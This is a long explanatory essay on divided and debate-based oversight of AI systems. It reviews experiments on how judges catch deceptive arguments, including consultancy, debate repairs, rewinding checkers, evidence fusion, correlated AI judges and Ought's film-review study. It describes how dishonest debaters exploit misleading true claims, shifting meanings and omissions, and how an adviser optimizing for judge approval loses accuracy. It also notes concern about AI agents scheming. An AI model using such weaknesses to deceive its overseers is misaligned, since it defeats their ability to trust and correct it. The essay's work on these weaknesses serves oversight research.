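A later experiment, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, removed the opponent. A single adviser saw a whole image, named what was in it, and chose four of its 36 squares to show the judge. The adviser gave whichever answer it could make the judge rate highest, though it wasn't trying to lie. When the judge had learned from random squares, searching harder for convincing answers made the adviser less accurate, by 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. Accuracy hardly fell when an opponent chose some of the squares.

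So a small input doesn't protect an overseer if an interested party chooses it. Christiano's scheme also requires people to check the overseer's response to every possible input, and nobody had done that for this judge. Teaching the judge how the adviser behaved did help. After training on squares the adviser had chosen, the judge identified 95.8% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 60.6% from random squares. That was slightly better than the best result for similar judges trained on debates, 92.3%. But the training relied on knowing the right answers, which people don't have when they oversee work they can't check themselves.

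### Knowledge that people cannot take apart

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the most serious objection to splitting the work this finely. People know many things that they can use only when they see a whole task. For example, a translator may have learned French from thousands of sentences without being able to state the rules they follow, and can use that knowledge only when shown a sentence.

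The French sentence "Elle m'a posé un lapin" means "She stood me up", and a French speaker understands it at once. If each overseer sees only a word or two, one reports that *posé* means "put" and another that *lapin* means "rabbit", and the group concludes that somebody put down a rabbit. An idiom dictionary would solve this case, but someone would first have to suspect an idiom, and each word looks ordinary on its own.

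Noticing deception may well depend on the same kind of knowledge. An experienced auditor can feel that a set of accounts is too tidy long before finding a false entry, and may not be able to explain why. Dai also applied the point to helpfulness. Working out what a user means, what they would object to and when to check with them draws on knowledge that people can't fully spell out. A group of overseers without this knowledge would take requests too literally without realising it.

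Christiano accepted much of this. He still proposed breaking tasks down, and conceded that translations would get worse because nobody would read the whole sentence. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", which could answer only the billion or so most common questions and would never solve some problems that a single person can.

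Christiano responded that the system might not need those abilities at the start, provided that enough impoverished overseers, working together, could reason their way to any level of ability given the right information. The system could then learn French later from dictionaries, texts and human translators, and store what it learned. Christiano didn't claim to know that the overseers could do this, and he said that finding a small set of questions from which all other reasoning could be built was an important open problem.

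This reply sacrifices some security as well as translation quality, because dictionaries and translators are outside sources that an adversary may have influenced. Christiano acknowledged that using them means weighing benefits against risks. He said his proposal might separate the security problem from the system's training but would not eliminate it. Dai thought the original dilemma would return. If the system learns from people by showing them large pieces of a task, an attack in those pieces can corrupt the people, and if it shows them small pieces, it doesn't learn what they know.

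When the task is detecting deception, the reply works best where people can say what they are looking for. A system could learn to check the comparison group in every drug trial, but it is much less clear how the system would learn an auditor's sense that a set of accounts is too tidy.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), tested a milder form of splitting. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but it may not reflect how they reached the answer. The more closely it does, the more faithful it is. The paper compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two methods that use subquestions. One test question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, which the model could split by asking itself when each band formed.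 In the first method, it answered both subquestions in one continuous text. In the second, it answered each in a separate context, without seeing the original question, and combined the answers afterwards.

The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections. In one test they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed, since a model that relies on its reasoning should be sensitive to mistakes in it. In another, the user named a wrong answer and said they thought it was correct. The model never mentioned this hint in the reasoning the researchers examined, so any loss of accuracy was a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

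| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no hint | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong hint (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The hint is a small example of context from someone who wants a particular answer. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts removed more than half of the hint's effect. The question-and-answer format can't explain this, because answering subquestions in a single context made the model more vulnerable to the hint than ordinary reasoning did. Separate contexts helped because the model couldn't see the hint while it answered the subquestions.

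Splitting the work across separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when there was no hint. With a wrong hint, the model was about 73% accurate with separate contexts and about 65% accurate with ordinary reasoning. On these figures, splitting would give more right answers overall only if more than about a third of questions came with a wrong hint. Some of the loss probably came from missing context. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them without fixing the problem.

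Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old. They had no direct access to the model's real reasoning, so they had to infer faithfulness from how its answers changed. The hint was also a single sentence from a user, which is a much weaker threat than a model trying to deceive its overseer.

Even when the subquestions were answered in separate contexts, the hint lowered the model's score by 9.2 points. The hint could still affect the result because the model had the original question, hint included, in its context when it chose the subquestions and again when it used the answers to reach a final verdict.

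## The view that it depends on how the parts are cut and rejoined

In the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the wrong hint could still mislead the model when it cut up the question and when it rejoined the answers. On a third view of splitting, whether divided oversight works depends on these two steps.

This view is consistent with the proof about identical parts, because designers can change what the proof takes as fixed. Designers can make a relation between parts, such as the order of two events, a separate part for someone to judge. They can also have overseers report more than "fine" or "not fine" to those above them.

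### A question about the claims together

Two repairs of this kind came from debates between people, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). One debater defended the right answer to a physics problem and the other defended a wrong one, before a judge who knew less physics than they did. The dishonest debater could dodge questions in free-flowing debates, so Barnes and Christiano imposed a structure. Each debater states several claims supporting their answer and objects to the other's claims. The next round takes up just one of the disputed claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

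This structure let a dishonest debater win by making true claims with a misleading implication. Suppose the question is whether the drug in the earlier example works, and the dishonest debater argues that it does by citing the report's three true statements. The honest debater has to dispute one of them, and she loses whichever she picks because all three are true.

To repair this, Barnes and Christiano added another question to every round, which they called the meta-debate: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can now accept all three statements but dispute that the conclusion follows from them. She can point out that 150 of the 200 patients who took the placebo also improved. If her opponent denies it, the judge can check the figure against the hospital's records.

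In the proof, the *n* parts become *n* + 1, and the new part contains all the claims in the round, so two reports that differ only in the order of their sentences no longer give the overseers identical parts. An omission is harder to detect, since the claims look the same whether or not a placebo group exists. The extra question helps with omissions only because an opponent can bring in something the claims left out.

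The question is also the same in every round. Nobody has to foresee which relation will matter, as they would with a rule that every event needs a date, because the opponent looks for whatever is misleading in each case. This demands a lot of the opponent, who may be unable to find the faulty step in a long "obfuscated" argument.

### Questioning a copy that doesn't know where the debate went

The second repair deals with words whose meaning shifts. Suppose a debater claims, like the clinic in the earlier example, that most patients have recovered and that people who have recovered need no more treatment. If the debate moves to the first claim, she can make it true by saying that "recovered" means the patients went home, and if it moves to the second, she can make that one true by saying it means they were cured.

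Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of the debater whenever she makes a statement. Her opponent can later ask the copy what "recovered" meant. The copy was saved before the debate moved to one of the claims, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. The opponent disputes the second claim if the copy answers "went home" and the first if it answers "cured". If the copy gives different answers at different times, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

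Police do something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms. In both cases, missing context makes deception easier to catch because the one who lacks it is the one who might be lying. The opponent still has to word the question carefully, since "Did you mean that they were cured?" might reveal to the copy which claim is under attack.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano needed substitutes in their experiments. One was a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement and answered on the debater's behalf. Another was to go back to the point where the word first came up whenever an answer surprised the other side, which relied on some good faith. They gave no success rates for either repair, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

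AI models are easy to copy. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) built a checking method on the same idea in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. The checker saves the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. They proved that a wrong result gets past the checker at most one time in three, and repeating the check lowers that chance. Unlike debate, the method doesn't need an honest opponent. In one test, the checker typically asked a digit classifier about 76 questions, while doing the largest computation directly would have needed about 67 million.

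The proof covers only computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers they rely on change. It also fails if the model has outside storage that the checker doesn't rewind, such as a shared file where an AI agent keeps notes.

### Adding up faint signs

Even when splitting has kept the evidence of deception, the way the verdicts are combined can lose it. Suppose that 1% of reports of some kind are deceptive, and that an overseer finds something slightly odd in each of a report's 20 parts. Each oddity is 1.5 times as likely in a deceptive report as in an honest one. The odds of deception start at 1 to 99, and one oddity raises them to 1.5 to 99, or about 1.5%. If the oddities are independent, apart from their link to deception, the factors multiply:

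(1 / 99) × 1.5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 33.6.

Odds of 33.6 to 1 are a probability of about 97%. Yet every overseer who judged a single part was right to think it was almost certainly fine. Whoever combines their verdicts will get 97% if they all report "1.5", but will have no reason for suspicion if they all report "fine".

Engineers have long studied this problem in networks of sensors. Sensors usually send short decisions instead of full measurements because power and bandwidth are limited (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*). Tsitsiklis points out in *Decentralized Detection* that a sensor could instead send the likelihood of its observation under each hypothesis, and the centre would still have everything it needs to make the best decision. An overseer of a report needs to send only one number. A score from 0 to 100 takes less than seven bits, which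 is far too little to carry a persuasive argument and small enough for even low-bandwidth overseers to send.

Overseers who can send only a yes or a no can still send something more useful than a verdict of "fine". Tsitsiklis warns against reading such messages as the sensor's own opinion, since the best messages may be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". In the example, every overseer should flag a part that is only 1.5 times as likely under deception as without it. One flag, taken as a verdict that the report is deceptive, would be wrong more than 98% of the time, but 20 flags together are strong evidence of deception.

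The figure of 97% depends on all 20 parts being odd, which may be rare even in deceptive reports. Suppose 90% of the parts are odd in a deceptive report and 60% in an honest one. An odd part still multiplies the odds of deception by 1.5, but a normal part now divides them by four. The probability of deception is then about 48% for a typical deceptive report, with 18 odd parts, and about 0.002% for a typical honest one, with 12. The combined score still separates the two very well, but it wouldn't justify an accusation without further checks.

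*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested the idea on security logs containing bundles of three faint signs. One bundle might be a login outside working hours, a device the person had never used and a jump in the amount of data they read, all within a few hours. Fixed rules for spotting single signs caught 25% of the bundles. One method that added up the signs for each person or service caught 70%, with 30 false alarms a day, and another caught 88%, with hundreds. When false alarms were limited to ten a day, the method that had caught 70% caught 37%, and the fixed rules caught none. Adding up the signs helped a lot, but it fell far short of catching every bundle at a false alarm rate that a small team could investigate.

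Degrees of suspicion are useful only if overseers report them honestly. Barnes and Christiano noticed that a debate with a single winner rewards overconfidence. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then in 98 cases out of 100 a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98%. They therefore scored debaters with a rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the overconfident debater loses more in the other two cases than she gains in the 98.

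### When one bad step is enough

Adding up suits a report with many faint signs, but it's the wrong rule for a chain of reasoning in which every step is necessary. Nineteen excellent steps can't make up for a false one, so the weakest-link rule seems natural. The trouble is that overseers also make mistakes about sound steps. If each overseer wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, independently of the others, a sound 20-step argument passes with a probability of

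0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 36%.

For 90% of sound arguments to pass, the overseers would have to cut their rate of wrong rejections to about 0.5% per step. They could instead accept arguments with up to two rejected steps, which would let about 92% of sound arguments pass. But an argument with one fatal step would then also pass about 75% of the time, even if the overseer of that step always rejected it.

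Giving probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other puts a probability on each. The paper acknowledges that the second debater can defeat an argument by giving low probabilities to many of the smaller claims. Even small doubts can be enough. If someone puts 95% on each of 20 true steps and treats them as independent, the conclusion gets only 36%.

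Designers can instead restrict how a debater may cut a claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have all sides agree at the start on how the answers to the parts will decide the whole claim, for example by requiring that every part hold or that a majority do. In their example, an AI system called Alice defends a statistical assumption, which counts as justified if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Her opponent, Bob, wants to find a false claim without reading all the papers.

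If Alice says that 66 papers support the assumption when in fact most don't, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim if he checks one paper at random, and ten checks would almost always find one. But if Alice says that 50 papers support it, a single false claim could be enough to change the answer, and one random check would find it only 2% of the time. The protocol of Li and colleagues therefore lets Bob object to how the question was cut into parts. If he shows that Alice's answer depends too much on small errors in the parts, she loses.

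This is a good rule against someone who chooses the cut to hide a flaw. But it also burdens honest people, because a 20-step chain is fragile in the same way as the 50 papers. A strict limit on fragility would exclude many long but sound arguments, and a loose one would leave Bob with more to check.

### Parts that fail together

The calculations with 20 parts all assumed that the parts were independent, which is the weakest point in the case for clever ways of rejoining. Suppose the 20 parts of the odd-looking report come from only four sources, and the five parts from each source repeat the same oddity. The four pieces of evidence then multiply the odds by 1.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 5, which gives a probability of deception of about 5%. Assuming independence would give 97%, so an honest author with an unusual style could come under suspicion.

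Tsitsiklis's results on what sensors should send also assume independence, and the problem becomes intractable without it. Independence can fail in the other direction. Forty payments just below the amount that requires a second signature may each look ordinary, and they are suspicious mostly because they are so alike. Scoring each payment separately and adding up the scores could miss that similarity.

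Barnes and Christiano dealt with a small version of the problem. A debater may know that two of her opponent's claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. If she gives each a 50% chance, and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will calculate a 25% chance that both are true, when the correct figure is 0%. Under their fix, she judges the second claim assuming the first is true, so she gives the first 50% and the second 0%.

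The same repair would work for the two overseers of the report on the director, each of whom knew the date of only one event. An overseer who is told that the sale was on 17 March before judging the loss of the contract can reject 10 March as the date of the loss and accept 24 March.

Conditioning on earlier answers doesn't help when nobody knows what the parts have in common. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this the centre of their case against relying on AI agents to do safety research, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. They imagine ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). All ten may rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, unknown to the people who combine the papers.

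Suppose each paper had an independent 20% chance of being wrong. All ten would then be wrong about once in ten million times. Suppose instead that all ten fail whenever their shared theory is false, and that it has a 10% chance of being false. All ten would then be wrong at least one time in ten. The combined assessment would be badly misleading even though no paper had overstated its own evidence and no one had meant to deceive.

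According to Bowkis and colleagues, such links can come from the training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that the agents share, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common methods and assumptions. They add that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Similarly, suppose someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match. Knowing one of these three results doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

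Random checks like Bob's only partly protect against a shared assumption. If the assumption makes all 66 of Alice's claims false, Bob will pick a false one on his first try. But he and the judge may not recognise it as false if they share the assumption.

Studies of AI judges suggest that shared errors are large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the same questions about how one sentence bears on another. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

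*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

With a correlation of 0.39 between them, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality should have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

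Choosing stronger models from different companies didn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each of which was right on 91% to 93% of one set of comparisons. They made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Including weaker models with downloadable weights added more independent information, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate on that set than the three strong models' vote.

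In both studies, all the judges saw the same item. Overseers who check different parts might make less correlated mistakes, since one confusing passage wouldn't mislead all of them. But if copies of one model check every part, a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others, and whoever writes the report can use it in every part.

### Who asks about the whole

The question about joint support also has a problem with context. Without an opponent who knows about the placebo group, an overseer has to think to ask about it and have access to the records of patients the report never mentions.

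Large tasks raise a further difficulty because no single judge can be shown every claim. Suppose one branch of an inquiry into the company examines the director's finances and another its contracts. The first reports that she sold most of her shares, and the second that the company lost its main contract. Both branches found the dates, but neither included them in its report. The judge at the top then sees the same two undated sentences as an investor, and can't tell whether the sale was suspicious. Rewriting each claim to stand alone might preserve the dates, if whoever rewrites it realises that they matter.

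Asking about every possible relation doesn't solve the problem either. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A report with 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs of sentences, nearly all of them irrelevant. Someone has to choose which relations to examine, and choosing well requires seeing the whole.

Giving one judge that view brings back the danger that small inputs were meant to remove, because the judge of a meta-debate reads all the claims in a round and the arguments of two debaters, one of whom may be lying. Of Barnes and Christiano's two repairs, the saved copy takes context away from a possible liar and gives the judge only a short extra answer to read, while the question about the whole makes the judge read more, some of it from the person who wants to mislead them.

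Some parts will also remain hard to judge however carefully people split the task. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming. Experts might disagree, and a mistake could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research. They also argue that existing methods can't satisfactorily recombine uncertain answers that are linked to each other. One of their suggestions is to have an AI agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. Human reviewers could then read all of the new studies, but they would be relying on an agent to decide what was worth keeping.

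## Do judges who see one step catch false arguments?

In an experiment published in January 2020, Ought tested divided oversight on claims about film reviews. Each judge saw one step of an argument for a claim, and Ought combined the judges' verdicts. With the most favourable settings, the result was right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. This was a relatively easy test, because a film review is much easier to judge than a body of safety research, and someone who reads a whole review can be nearly certain whether a claim about it is true.

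### Arguments made of real quotes

In each trial an expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for the claim from a few subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. The quotes were genuine, so an argument for a false claim had to rely on selective quotation or bad inference.

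A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes that might show that a step didn't follow or that a supporting quote was out of context. Rebuttals could contain only Ebert's words, so this expert couldn't explain anything to the judges.

Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. No judge saw the review. Ought called this version depth 2 and compared it with two simpler ones. At depth 1, judges saw the main claim with quotes directly beneath it, and at depth 0 they saw only the main claim.

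The experts wrote 51 arguments. Ought analysed the 49 that had at least four judgements on every step. Of these, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. At depth 2, the 49 arguments had 207 steps in total, about four each. The three versions together received 2,722 judgements.

Two settings turned the judges' probabilities into a verdict. The first was a percentile, which set how much weight the doubters got. If four judges give a step probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, below the average of 25%. The second was a threshold, and a step passed only if its percentile figure exceeded it. Under the weakest-link rule, a claim passed only if every step did.

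### What the judges caught

After seeing the data, Ought chose the settings for each depth separately, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |

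The figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 arguments. Depth 0 is a useful check on the fitting because its judges had no evidence. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, yet well-chosen settings brought their accuracy to 55%. The results for depths 1 and 2 are far enough above 55% to suggest that the judges learned something from the arguments, but too close to each other to show that the extra layer of subclaims helped.

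The 91% precision is based on only 11 accepted claims, ten of them true. Even ignoring the fitting, a sample that small is compatible with a long-run precision anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. In reaching that precision, the judges also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate given for a step, so the system relied on a few sceptical judges to catch false claims. One such judge could be enough to reject an argument that had received about 32 judgements. Averaging would have worked badly because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their mean estimate was usually above 50% even for claims that the experts knew to be false.

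Other settings did much worse. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave an accuracy of 59% and let through about a third of the false claims. The median with a threshold of 75% gave an accuracy of 55%. Raising the threshold from 23% to 29% at the 1st percentile lowered accuracy by only two points, so the best result wasn't entirely luck, but a team that had to fix its settings in advance could easily have done little better than one that rejected every claim.

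Judges who saw one step could spot some arguments for false claims with few false alarms. When each step was scored by the 25th percentile of its judgements, the weakest step scored below 25% in nine arguments for false claims and in only one for a true claim. But most arguments for false claims had no step that scored that low.

### A quote that needs the rest of the review

Ought examined the mistakes made under the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold to find out why false claims got through. It counted nine accepted false claims, but the precision and recall it reported for those settings imply eight. It attributed three of the acceptances to ambiguous or figurative language.

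The false claim about high-school activists rested on the quotes "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The second expert knew that the activists were adults but could not show it, because rebuttals were limited to 200 characters and the clues were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000. A 300-character quote would have been enough in some similar cases, but not in this one.

Suppose the supporting quotes alone make the claim 80% likely. To bring it down to 10%, the odds have to fall from 4 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 36. Four scattered clues that each divide the odds by 2.5 would be enough. If the rebuttal has room for only one of them, the odds are still 1.6 to 1 in favour, or about 62%, so even a judge who reasons perfectly from that rebuttal will wrongly pass the step at a threshold of 50%.

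In this case, splitting the task hid a flaw even though an opponent knew exactly what the flaw was. Ought suggested letting rebuttals make their own claims. The second expert could then write that the activists were adults and support that with quotes that someone else could dispute. The judge would get a clear statement of the missing context, but the argument would be larger and have more steps to check.

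### Evidence that isn't there

Judges more often failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. This happened in eight of the nine cases and had less to do with the length of the quotes.

One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. Four subclaims supported it: that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. All four sound relevant, but they leave out what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was in fact the film's artistic treatment of history.

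The judge of the main claim saw all four subclaims side by side and could have noticed that they left a gap without reading the review. The review was needed only to find out what belonged there. The failure was therefore partly due to inattention, and the rules made it worse because the second expert couldn't point to the gap by quoting a sentence. Barnes and Christiano later let opponents in their debates ask whether the claims together support the answer, which would have allowed an opponent to raise the gap.

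People also miss gaps when they see the whole argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an image, a short account of a moral situation, and an AI model's complete reasoning about it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest had a planted error. Each participant saw one case and said whether the reasoning contained an error.

| | Participants who reported an error |
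|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Six AI models had the same weakness, catching 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Park and colleagues point out that an omission, unlike a contradiction, leaves nothing on the page for the reader to find. They also acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would make the 39.4% look worse than it is.

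Detection depended heavily on the prompt. Models caught 31% of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general, and 79% when given a list of error types to look for. The false-alarm rate on sound reasoning was about 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. If Ought had asked its judges to name what was missing from each step, they might have caught the claim about the film banned in China. They would have been less likely to succeed in the example about the high-school activists, where the step looked complete.

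### The comparison Ought did not make

Ought didn't have ordinary judges read the whole review and judge the same claims. The experts did read it, but Ought used their opinions as the right answers, and one of them had written the claim. The experiment therefore shows that judges who saw one step did better than judges who saw no evidence, but not how splitting the review affected accuracy.

Much of the error had other causes. On a second look, three of the false claims that the judges accepted were not necessarily false. Eight of the 12 true claims that they rejected under the same settings involved mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. Since a review takes only a few minutes to read, people who read it would probably have done better than 69%, but nobody knows by how much.

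Ought called its analysis exploratory and listed further problems. The experts who wrote the claims and arguments were employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and they were told to pick claims that suited depth 2. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, though Ought excluded those who said this had affected them. Judges of the main claim could read up to 600 characters at depth 2 and up to 400 at depth 1, yet depth 2 still had no clear advantage.

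### Model judges and maths

The closest study to the missing comparison uses language models to judge maths solutions. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had a small model write step-by-step solutions to problems ranging from primary-school to competition level. Other models then labelled each step as correct, wrong, or correct in itself but built on an earlier mistake.

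In one version, the judge saw the problem and the solution up to the step it was checking. In the other, the judge first picked out the step's premises, which are the earlier steps it relied on. It then checked the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against those premises alone.

In flawed solutions to competition problems, GPT-4o labelled 70% of the steps correctly when it saw only the premises, compared with 51% when it saw the whole solution. On correct solutions, however, seeing only the premises lowered its accuracy from 99% to 92%. Under the weakest-link rule, that drop would cut a ten-step solution's chance of passing from about 87% to 43% if the mistakes were independent. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge, fell from 91% to 51% on correct solutions and did worse overall when it saw only the premises.

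Some of the gain came from differences other than hiding the rest of the solution. The judge with the whole solution answered one question about each step, while the judge with the premises answered two, either of which could fail the step. A simple program, rather than the judge, then traced mistakes forward to the steps that depended on them. On primary-school problems, this tracing accounted for most of GPT-4o's improvement. The share of errors identified rose from 13% to 45% for inherited mistakes, but only from 48% to 55% for steps that were themselves wrong.

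The judge had also read everything up to that step in order to choose the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues show that seeing only a small part of the text can help after someone who has seen more of the text has selected that part. The selection is fairly easy in maths, where the better models found at least 88% of the true premises. Nobody could list the premises needed to decide whether a film's activists are in high school.

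Other work suggests that directing a judge's attention may matter more than limiting what it can see. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), model reviewers who each focused on one chunk of a proof found more errors than a single reading of the whole proof did. Smaller chunks worked even better. With this approach, a reviewer can focus on a few lines and still look up a definition elsewhere in the proof.

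Length alone can be a problem. Xu et al. (2026) found in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* that a weaker model working through very long inputs in chunks can beat GPT-4o reading everything at once, because accuracy drops faster and faster as the input grows. Ebert's reviews are far too short for this to matter, but it could matter for the records of a large company.

The content of the narrow view matters more than its size. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judge's recall of errors in a text rose by 32 percentage points when it could consult the material from which the text was generated. The most relevant 11% of that material preserved 98% of the recall. For a review of 5,000 characters, 11% is 550 characters, about as much as Ought's judges could read. But Ought's judges got half of their quotes from someone arguing for the claim, whether or not it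 was true, and the other half from an opponent who could add only quotes.

### Faults that lie outside the step

Even a judge who sees a well-chosen part of an argument will miss some faults. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), which tests quick automatic checks on a model's reasoning as the model writes it, notes that checks on single steps can't establish whether a solution answers the right problem, follows a sensible strategy or starts from valid premises. They can also reject good steps. For example, "*x*² = 9, so *x* = 3" is wrong in general, because *x* could be −3, but it is right if the problem says that *x* is a length.

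*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also points out that a plausible step may look suspicious only once its consequences appear. Suppose a problem gives a train's speed as 90 miles an hour, but the solution uses 90 kilometres an hour. Nothing looks odd until the train arrives later than the timetable in the problem allows. An overseer who checks the first step against what came before, without the original problem, has no reason to object, and the overseer of the last step may blame the wrong calculation.

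One remedy is to stop an unsupported claim from being used to support later ones. The method in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) tests each claim only against those it has already found sound, and discards any that fail. This helps only if the checker catches the mistake. If it accepts the speed in the train example, every later step follows correctly from that speed.

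None of these tests involved a solver that was trying to fool the judge. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that planted errors were easier to catch than errors a model had made on its own. When GPT-4o saw the whole solution, it scored 75% on primary-school solutions with planted errors and 54% on those with natural errors. Someone who wants a false argument to pass would look for errors that are hard to catch, so scores on planted errors may overstate how well judges catch false arguments.

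### Ten minutes each

Before Ought studied judging, it tried dividing the work itself among people who knew little about it. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took part in a relay. Each had ten minutes to work on a mathematical puzzle that required a computer program, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

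The comparison is unfair to the relay because 15 of the puzzles got at most five players, or 50 minutes of work, and the volunteers were new to the format. Ought concluded only that a relay of beginners was probably less efficient than one person. One player later recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, and the least when faced with ten pages of notes.

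The longest chain ran to 41 players and failed, probably because one faulty line of code mishandled the first digit of each number. The line was still there at the end because ten minutes was too short for any player to understand the program well enough to find it. The fault was accidental, but a deliberately planted one would have been just as hard to find.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared a relay of language models with a single model working alone. The models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player had to discover that some lamps showed the correct settings for two dials. A summary of the rules fitted into 300 characters, and a model that received it nearly always did well. In the relay, eight agents played one game each and left a 300-character note for the next. The single agent played all eight games and remembered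 everything.

All six models learned less in the relay, losing between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. To find out where the loss arose, Liu changed what the agents could read. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, out of five marks, on the ten games where its relay did worst:

| What each new agent received | Average score in games 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
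| A note of the same length written from the record of every game | 3.47 |
| The record itself, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every game | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. A single summary caused some, but most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Asking for better notes, such as a list of what the writer had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

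Liu's explanation is that some rules become visible only when a player compares several games, so an agent that has seen one game doesn't know which of its observations will matter later. It leaves them out, and the next agent can't compare them with its own. An overseer who sees one of forty similar payments has the same problem. The note "nothing unusual" is honest, but it leaves out the amount and the supplier's name, which someone would need to see the pattern.

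A single handover of a task with a clear goal seems to do much less harm. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), coding agents took over unfinished jobs from other agents. When one model took over after the first test results, the code preserved most of what it needed. It solved 48% of the jobs with only the code and 56% with the full record of its predecessor's work, a difference of six jobs in 75.

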